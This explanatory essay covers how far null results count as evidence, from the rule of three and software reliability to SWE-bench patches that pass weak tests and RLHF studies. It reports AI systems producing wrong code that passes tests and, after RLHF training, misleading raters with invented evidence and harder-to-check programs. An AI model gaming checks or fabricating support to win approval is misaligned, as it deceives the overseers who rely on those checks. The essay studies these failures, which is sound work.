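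More null results can weaken the case for absence in this way too, if a working check would sometimes have raised a false alarm. A smoke alarm that has stayed quiet through years of burnt toast probably has a flat battery. Suppose a working check has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, with each run independent, but there is a 0.05 probability that the check is broken and always reports nothing. If the prior probability of a fault is 30%, eleven null results in a row lower it to about 8%. Fifty raise it back to about 28%, because a working check would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm by then. The check is therefore probably broken, and a broken check provides no evidence about the fault.

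## A long run without a failure

If a check works and its runs are independent, a series of null results limits how often failures can be occurring. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that any one trial ends in a failure. A trial might be one patient taking a drug or one run of a program. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability

P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

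If each case fails independently with probability p, the miss rate of a series of n cases, meaning the probability that it contains no failure, is (1 − p)^n. If a drug harms one patient in 100, a trial with 50 patients will contain no harmed patient with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. With 3,000 patients, that probability is less than one in a trillion.

### The rule of three

Usually nobody knows p, so the useful calculation starts from the clean run and works back to the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced it. By convention this is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

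n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the *rule of three*, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urge surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. For shorter series the rule's bound is too high. After ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. Richard Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 25.6%.

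The bound doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. It means that with any higher rate, a clean run this long would have happened less than 5% of the time. A probability for p itself requires a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Weighting each rate by the chance that it would produce a clean run, and integrating from 0 to 1, gives an average rate of

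∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

which is also the probability that the next trial fails.

| | 50 clean trials | 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| Rule of three, 3/n | 6.0% | 0.10% |
| Uniform-prior estimate, 1/(n + 2) | 1.9% | 0.033% |

The estimate is about a third of the bound because it is an average, while the bound is close to a worst case.

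The uniform prior is a strange assumption about a drug, since it puts the first patient's chance of harm at one half. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. The Jeffreys prior, another popular choice, gives an estimate of 1/(2n + 2), about half the uniform estimate. The paper recommends using a prior based on real knowledge instead. If what pharmacologists know about similar drugs counts as much as observing 998 patients without harm, the estimate after 50 actual patients is 1/1,050, or 0.095%, and the upper bound falls from about 6% to 0.3%. After 3,000 actual patients the estimate is 0.025%, against 0.033% from the uniform prior. The choice of prior therefore matters much more for the small trial than for the large one.

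*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine risks. A device might have ten parts, each of which has passed 3,000 trials. The rule bounds each part's failure rate at 0.1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 1% for the device. But if the ten failure rates add up to r, the chance that no part fails in its trials is about e^(−3,000r), which is 5% when r is 0.1%. The evidence therefore supports a bound of 0.1% for the whole device, a tenth of the sum.

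### Five minutes of flight

A drug trial with 3,000 patients is large, but it can still miss a serious side effect. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial. If a million people then took the drug, about 100 would have the reaction.

Three thousand trials may be very few for a program. A digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so it gets through 50 in five seconds and 3,000 in five minutes. At that rate, a bound of 0.1% per input would allow a failure every 100 seconds.

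A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that equipment meets this requirement would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

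Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same impasse by a Bayesian route. They treat failures as arriving at random at a constant rate per hour, and start with a prior that favours no rate over any other. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must already have done so for a billion.

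A better prior is of limited help. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the prior that gets her to 50% already gave the program a 45.8% chance before the test, so nearly all of her final confidence came from the prior. She might appeal to the record of the method that produced the program, but even if the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the uniform prior gives its next product a 1 in 12 chance of failing to meet the requirement, which is too high for an airline.

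In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways to shorten the test. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive. Running the tests faster than real time helps if the system seldom receives an input. At 0.1 seconds per test, a system that gets one input a month would need 16 days of testing, but one that gets ten inputs a second would need over a million years.

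Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new bug, so engineers need another long clean run to trust the repaired program.

Airlines could instead have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This multiplies the reliability only if the versions fail independently, and inferring independence from a test with no joint failures is itself an argument from ignorance. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent. A 100-year test would have a sensitivity of only about 8%,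 so the testers would probably see no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but point out that confidence is then limited by how far one can trust the testing equipment and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, had already shown that without very strong assumptions about how well testers detect errors, no amount of testing can give arbitrarily high confidence. A faulty oracle is a shared blind spot, like the dead beacons. If there is a 6% chance that the oracle can't recognise a certain kind of failure, even a billion clean runs can't establish a 95% bound for that failure.

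Testing is still useful for more modest targets. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor may have to work on all but one demand in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or three weeks of testing at a minute each. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of about this size, but the two deny it and say that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

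### Trials that resemble later use

The failure rate p depends on both the program and how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They wrote in 1993 that nobody could convert a rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

A program might fail on a tenth of the inputs that contain foreign addresses, which make up 0.5% of the tests but 30% of what customers enter. The failure rate in testing is then 0.05%, so there is a 22% chance that 3,000 tests will all pass. If they do, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 0.1%, but customers would see a rate of 3%. The same error can occur with a fixed test suite that programmers wrote to check one repair, or with a drug trial that excludes the elderly patients who will later take most of the drug.

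If the testers know how often each kind of input occurs in real use, they can correct for the difference. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random testing with the distribution of inputs and with prior assumptions about the failure rate. The inputs don't have to be equally likely. But the testers still have to know the distribution, and a radically new system may have no record of use to take it from.

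### Impossible, or not yet?

The programs discussed so far all have a failure rate above zero. But a program might have no faults and so never fail. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and that otherwise the program fails once in a million inputs. After three thousand inputs without a failure, the chance that it has no faults is still almost exactly 10%, because a faulty program would nearly always pass that many too. After three million, the chance is 69%.

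People make the same kind of judgement about ordinary events. A child who has never heard a certain form of sentence has to work out whether it is ungrammatical or just hasn't come up. Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater studied such judgements in two experiments, reported in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. Participants played a game like Minesweeper, in which they inspected a sample of locations in an area and judged whether somebody had cleared it of mines.

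If nobody has cleared the area and a share q of the locations hold mines, k inspections will all find nothing with probability (1 − q)^k. In a cleared area they are certain to find nothing. The odds that the area is clear therefore rise by a factor of 1/(1 − q)^k. If an uncleared area would have mines at 30% of locations, eight empty locations multiply the odds by about 17, which raises an even chance to 95%. If it would have mines at 5%, the same eight multiply the odds by only 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. Multiplying the odds by 20 takes 9 empty locations in the first case and 59 in the second. An absence should count for more when it was less expected, which is the prediction Hsu and colleagues tested.

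Participants treated some absences as coincidence and others as a sign of a real pattern, as a simple Bayesian model predicts. The game made this judgement easier than it is in life, though, because players could see at a glance how common mines were. A patient wondering whether a drug is safe can't see how often a harmful drug would have hurt someone by now.

### When the missing cases could not have appeared

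A player of the mine game can be sure that inspecting the right location would reveal a mine. But in many samples, something has removed the relevant cases before the observer sees them. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice this.

In their first experiment, 100 students played scientists on an unexplored island. All saw 20 small birds with an invented property, "plaxium blood". Half learned that the expedition had time to collect only small birds, and the other half that it had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many of ten pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice or lizards would have the property.

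The students whose expedition collected only small birds could learn nothing about owls from the lack of plaxium-positive owls, since no owl could have entered the sample. In the other group, the lack was evidence that owls don't have plaxium blood, because an owl that had it could have appeared in the sample. Bayesian reasoning therefore predicts that this group would be less willing than the first to think that owls have it, and they were. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without an effect, was 13.6 in favour of a difference between the groups.

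Some students also saw five other animals without plaxium. This sharply reduced the estimates of students whose expedition had collected only small birds. The other students' estimates did not clearly fall, presumably because they had already inferred from the animals missing from their sample that such animals lacked plaxium.

In the second experiment, a robot collected rocks on an imaginary planet. For one group its claw was too small to pick up large rocks, and for the other it used a camera that detected plaxium in rocks of any size. The 225 participants rated how likely larger rocks were to contain plaxium after seeing two, six and twelve small ones. The groups did not clearly differ after two rocks, but the Bayes factor for a difference was over 2,700 after six and over 10,000 after twelve. The camera group treated a longer run without a large rock as stronger evidence that large rocks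 lacked plaxium, as (1 − p)^n requires.

Participants did worse when large rocks were missing because they were rare. In the third experiment, with 789 participants, one size of rock was about six times as common as the other, and everybody saw nine small rocks. If plaxium is equally common in rocks of all sizes, the chance of drawing nine small ones is about 25% when small rocks predominate and about one in 40 million when large rocks do. Participants with the camera should therefore have drawn a much stronger conclusion when large rocks predominated, while those with the small claw should have drawn none in either case. Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign of that pattern here or in three similar experiments. It appeared only in the fourth experiment, after they raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and displayed the two kinds of rock in columns side by side.

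Their model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at above 0.9 in three experiments and at 0.84 in Experiment 3, although the researchers set most of its parameters by hand without optimising them. The model and the participants differed most over cases that the filter hid. If an expedition keeps only animals that test positive for plaxium, it throws away any small birds that test negative, so 20 positive small birds don't show that most small birds have plaxium. The model allows for this, but participants mostly did not. They noticed that no owls were in the sample, although owls could have been, but they seem to have overlooked the small birds that the filter excluded.

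These participants also knew about the filter. In the experiments with rocks, they had to pass a test on the instructions before they could continue. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory people may not know that the cases they see have been filtered, and give the example of a manager who judges what makes a good employee from the people the company hired. A drug company that follows up only patients who renew their prescriptions has the same problem. It may collect 3,000 reports without a side effect, but its bound of 0.1% applies only to patients who renew, and the count leaves out anyone who stopped taking the drug because it made them ill.

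## AI-written patches that pass their tests

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying every possible pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a negligible fraction of the pairs, and might miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that engineers can't show that such a mechanism is correct by treating it as a black box, and have to reason about its structure.

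Passing tests cannot prove a program correct unless they cover every possible input, an exception that *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. But a programmer who releases a program after its tests pass rarely claims to have proved it correct. She thinks it is probably correct, and how probable that is depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which is the chance that at least one would have failed if the program were wrong. On his website, John D. Cook also recommends considering how probable an error is rather than whether one is possible, and he adds that proofs can contain mistakes too.

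The rule of three gives no bound here, because a project's test suite is not a random sample of how people use the program. Researchers can still estimate the suite's sensitivity by finding out how many wrong programs have passed it. AI-written code now gives them thousands of cases to look at.

### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

Most of those cases come from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an *issue*, a bug report or request filed with the project. A human programmer resolved it by submitting a proposed change, called a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merged. The AI gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change, called a *patch*. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely used to report how well their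 models program.

The AI does not see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and should catch a patch that breaks something else. A patch counts as correct if it passes all of them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed in the pull request. A patch can therefore break code that other test files cover and still be accepted.

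Here the fault is a wrong patch, the null result is passing every test, and a false alarm is rejecting a correct patch.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python algebra library that can store expressions without evaluating them. With evaluation off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are integers. SymPy takes the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises this error if Python treats the result as true. With evaluation off, Python treated the result as true for every coordinate.

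The human programmer changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is definitely not zero. An AI tool called CodeStory instead made the program skip the check whenever evaluation is off. Both patches let a user create the point (1, 2), and the benchmark accepts both. But CodeStory's patch also lets a user create the point (i, 1), which the program is supposed to refuse. None of the tests for this task tried that, so their sensitivity to this fault was zero, however many times they were run.

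### Wrong patches among the passing ones

Wang and colleagues looked for more patches like this one. They took three AI tools that had each attempted all 500 tasks. Of the 1,500 attempts, 877 produced patches that passed the benchmark's tests. First they ran every test that the projects' developers had written, including the files that the benchmark leaves out. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passes.

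Then they compared each patch with the human fix. Their program, PatchDiff, gives a language model both versions and asks it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 of the patches (29.6%). A difference in behaviour does not make a patch wrong, so Wang and colleagues studied 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
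| Certainly right | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else, as CodeStory's did. Half of the 22 would have passed the developers' full set of tests. In the undecided cases, the issue usually did not include enough detail to judge the patch. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file and load them again. An AI's patch fixed this but left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object that draws it. The human fix kept the canvas available, but nobody had written down whether users needed it.

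If 28.6% of all 260 patches were wrong, that is about 74. Another 23 failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff had found no difference in them, which brings the total to 97, or 11% of the 877. The resulting inflation of the tools' scores is given as 6.2 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 6.4 in its introduction and results. The higher figure fits the counts better, since 97 out of 1,500 attempts is about 6.5%.

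The true share of wrong patches is probably above 11%. The estimate counts as right every undecided patch and nearly every patch in which PatchDiff found no difference. Counting a patch as right because PatchDiff found no difference is itself an argument from ignorance, and nobody has measured how often PatchDiff misses one. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

Wang and colleagues do not report the tests' sensitivity, but their counts allow a rough estimate. If all 623 attempts that the tests rejected were wrong, the tools made 720 wrong attempts in total and the tests caught about 87% of them. With no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 0.13. A pass cuts the odds that a patch is wrong to about a seventh, which lowers the probability from 48% to 11%. If the undecided patches were wrong too, the sensitivity would be only about 70%.

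### Tests that reject correct patches

This arithmetic assumes that every failing patch was wrong, but the tests are less reliable than that. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which it picked because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

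In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accept only one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behavior that the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the programmer fixed three in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three.

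METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much lower figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 issues. The maintainers judged that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The two results measure different things, because an overly strict test may have rejected only patches that were wrong anyway.

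To see what this does to the likelihood ratio, let k be the number of the 623 rejected attempts that were really right. On Wang and colleagues' estimate, 97 of the accepted patches were wrong and 780 were right, so the sensitivity and the false alarm rate are

s = (623 − k) / (720 − k)

a = k / (780 + k)

A low value of k is 23, which comes from applying METR's rate of 1 in 27 to the 623. A deliberately extreme value is 246, which assumes that all three tools wrote correct patches for all 82 flawed tasks and still failed them.

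| Rejected attempts that were right | s | a | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of a wrong patch before the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 | 48% |
| 23 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 46% |
| 246 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 32% |

The probability that a passing patch is wrong is 11% in every row, because that figure comes from examining the patches that passed. The false-alarm rate changes how much of the improvement is due to the tests. In the last row, the tools were right more often before testing, so the tests contributed less to the improvement.

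This matters when applying the ratio to a different AI. Suppose 80% of an AI's patches are wrong before testing. A patch that passes then has a 35% chance of being wrong if the ratio is 0.13, and a 52% chance if it is 0.27. A test suite may catch nearly all crude errors but very few subtle ones, so both figures assume that the other AI makes the same kinds of mistakes.

Some models pass the over-strict tests anyway. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had identified as almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned from its training data. A pass on such a task is evidence that the model has learned the project's history, but little evidence of how it would handle a new bug. OpenAI has stopped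 reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of this and the flawed tests.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Again many tests are too strict, but some are too lax. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often chose the label "low-coverage tests", meaning that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's automated pipeline put that figure at 4.1%.

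The first audit was unlikely to find lax tests, since it looked only at tasks that a model kept failing. In the second, reviewers looked only at the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the estimate of 30% counts the other 445 as sound because the filter did not flag them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits' estimates for over-strict or ambiguous tasks are of the same order of magnitude, but the separate audit gives no figure for lax tests.

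### Planting bugs on purpose

*Mutation testing* measures a test suite's sensitivity without waiting for real mistakes. The tester introduces a bug into a working program by making a small change, runs the tests, and records whether any fail. Each altered program is called a *mutant*. The traditional changes are simple, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The method goes back to a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

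Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its tests use orders of £30 and £80. A tester changes "£50 or more" to "more than £50". Both tests still pass, so this altered program, called a mutant, survives. A test with an order of exactly £50 would catch it. If the suite rejects 30 of 40 mutants, its estimated sensitivity is 0.75. Some survivors may behave exactly like the original program, so they are not bugs. If four of the ten survivors are like that, the suite rejected 30 of 36 real bugs, and the estimate rises to 0.83. If the suite also never rejects correct code, a pass multiplies the odds of a bug by about 0.17.

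The estimate applies to real bugs only to the extent that the planted bugs resemble them. Testers who plant bugs by altering existing lines cannot easily imitate the omission of a needed line, and AI-written patches do contain omissions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 AI patches that had passed weak tests but failed stronger ones. It attributed 35 of the failures to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others, and 47 to faulty logic.

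Their own version of mutation testing uses a language model to invent more realistic bugs. It has two stages:

1. **Coverage.** The model writes new tests for each task, and then loosens any that demand details of the human fix. Software finds the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and the model writes further tests for the lines that no test has reached.
2. **Mutation.** The model writes patches that are wrong but pass the benchmark's tests. Three models vote on whether each one is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the human fix. For each wrong patch that survives the tests so far, the model writes a test to reject it. If the tests reject a patch that is equivalent to the human fix, it relaxes them.

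These mutants show where the tests have gaps, but they cannot be used to estimate the tests' sensitivity as a random set could, because the model designs them to survive. The first stage produced tests that rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 198 of the 500 tasks, and the second stage raised that number to 251.

In one of those tasks, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The benchmark's test tried only the password "secret". At least 25 AI patches left out the step that converts other values, such as numbers, into text, and all of them passed. Because these patches made the same mistake, their agreement would have been no evidence that any of them was right.

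Yu and colleagues' new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier tool that also added tests to the benchmark, rejected only 105 of the same patches. UTBoost was not very sensitive, so its few rejections were weak evidence that the benchmark's tests were nearly complete.

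Yu and colleagues call all 2,184 patches incorrect. They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks, which had required details of the human fix. Leaving out those 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. They also sorted a sample of 100 rejected patches by type of error, but their list has no category for a patch that was correct after all, so the sample gives limited support for the rejections. Wang and colleagues could not decide on two-thirds of their own sample, and I suspect that some of the 2,184 patches are also undecidable.

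The same arithmetic gives a lower sensitivity for the benchmark's original tests, which rejected 3,959 of 15,000 attempts by thirty agents. If those attempts and the 2,184 that the new tests rejected were all wrong, the original tests caught about 64% of the wrong patches. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then about 0.36, nearly three times the figure from Wang and colleagues' counts. Counting only the 1,683 rejections, the sensitivity would be about 70%.

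Part of the gap comes from the method, because the new tests are a more thorough check for faults than reading 77 patches. The agents are also better, since 74% of their attempts pass, compared with 58% for the three earlier tools. A better agent probably makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that tests catch, so its remaining mistakes are harder to detect. Training models to pass tests would strengthen this effect by removing the errors that tests can detect and leaving the others. If so, a test suite's sensitivity falls as the AI improves, even if the tests stay the same.

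PatchDiff and SWE-ABS also need a correct fix for comparison, which they have because a human had already solved the problem. A programmer who asks an AI to fix a new bug has no such fix. She can plant bugs in the AI's patched program and check whether the tests fail, but this measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, which may already be wrong.

### What maintainers would merge

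A project may not want a patch even if it does what the issue asks. METR asked four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI patches as they would in real life. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged.

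The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with a 34% acceptance rate a score of 50%. After this correction, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Without the correction, the proportion is higher. The trade publication LeadDev puts it at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

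The correction assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as they turned down the human ones. METR warns that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% figure too high and the AI patches look worse than they are. The maintainers also reviewed without the automated checks that projects normally run, and METR told them not to mind if a patch lacked its own tests, which favoured the AI. None of the models could revise a patch after criticism, as a human contributor usually can, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

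Tests detect patches that maintainers would reject less reliably than they detect wrong code. Five models each attempted 95 issues, and 210 of the 475 attempts failed the tests. If half of the 265 passing patches were also unacceptable, the tests caught 210 of about 342 unacceptable patches, or 61%. METR's patches were also small, since the human fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. The human fixes in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks changed over 500 lines, and a change of that size can contain more faults that no test covers.

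The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches were that the patches did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were badly written. Better tests could catch the first two faults. A patch that is merely verbose or ignores the project's conventions still behaves correctly, so tests of behaviour will not catch it.

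## Raters who check an AI's answer and find no error

Test suites work only for programs. For most other AI output, a person called a *rater* reads the answer and decides whether it is correct. A rater who finds no error has a null result, and its weight as evidence depends on how often raters miss wrong answers. They miss many, and in one experiment their miss rate rose after researchers trained the model to win approval.

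In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers ask people to judge a sample of a model's answers. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers use those judgements to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will approve of. Then they adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, argues that the most compelling way to understand the method's effect is through the style of the answers. A hurried rater can judge style much faster than truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model this way affects raters' judgement. The result is early and comes from two 7-billion-parameter models, which are far weaker than the models people now use.

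### Ten minutes for each program

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs that a model had written for problems from the APPS benchmark. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired twenty students and, after a trial round, dropped those who were careless or seemed to be pasting in ChatGPT's opinion. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

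Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of such programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in for the raters. In a pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, using simple inputs without large numbers or long strings. The stand-in therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the full set, meaning those that the untrained model's programs passed most often. Its rewards correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. The raters' judgements correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

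After the model's training, the raters approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but the programs were correct hardly more often. The raters' error rate, counting both kinds of mistake, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Their miss rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues, who call this the false positive rate, calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the problems can't explain the rise.

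Raters spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs than the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs tended to pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model had never seen the raters' tests, but it had trained on simple tests like the ones raters write.

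The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the full test set and the trained model's only 32.6%. A rater saw at once that the better program had left out a condition. The rater couldn't follow the worse one, so they wrote three tests for it instead, all of which it passed.

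In another problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked at the two previous people in the queue without checking that there were any, which is the kind of error raters often look for first. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it made that check and passed five of the rater's tests.

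Nine of the ten raters made more errors after training. With so few raters, the result is only just significant (p = .049), so the 18.3-point rise in the miss rate is a rough estimate.

### Three minutes for each story

The second task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading a passage that long takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so the raters could at best search it for support. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model.

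Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to any question they like.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
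| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

Both versions of the model made up evidence. Before training, some of its quotations were nonsense, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

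*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues at the University of Aveiro, 2025) reports a similar pattern but does not measure miss rates. Participants judged answers from several chatbots in three rounds of varying difficulty. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed.

A time limit restricts raters' sensitivity to errors, but we cannot tell from this study how much of the miss rate it caused, because Wen and colleagues did not vary it. They note that developers often collect feedback from untrained, anonymous users who may spend a minute on an answer. If so, three minutes from a paid, screened rater is a fairly generous check.

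### When approval stops being evidence

Suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong and that raters accept 80% of the correct ones. With a miss rate of 41.0%, raters accept 40 correct answers and 20.5 wrong ones out of every 100, so 34% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a miss rate of 65.1%, they accept 32.6 wrong ones, and the share rises to 45%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance, for wrong answers relative to correct ones, rises from 0.51 (0.41/0.8) to 0.81 (0.651/0.8). Someone who still assumes the lower miss rate will expect 34 of every 100 accepted answers to be wrong when about 45 are.

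Raters' approval is not evidence that an answer is correct if they accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. If they accept wrong answers more often than correct ones, approval is evidence that the answer is wrong.

On the stories with the task-specific reward, the raters seem to have passed that point. If half of the answers are right, the raters' error rate is the average of their miss rate and their false alarm rate. An error rate of 58.5% and a miss rate of 65.1% then imply that they rejected about 52% of the correct answers and accepted 48%, so an acceptance raises the probability that an answer is wrong from 50% to about 58%. The exact figures are uncertain because the error rate and miss rate come from somewhat different sets of questions, the model may not have been right exactly half the time, and the study counted "not sure" as a rejection.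 But whenever half of the answers are right and raters err more than half the time, they accept wrong answers more often than correct ones.

A fall in raters' sensitivity does not necessarily make the accepted answers worse. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are right, 30 contain an obvious error that raters catch 90% of the time, and 20 contain a subtle error that they catch 10% of the time. Training the model against the raters removes the obvious errors, either because the model now gets those 30 answers right or because it gets them wrong in a subtler way.

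| | Before training | Obvious errors corrected | Obvious errors made subtle |
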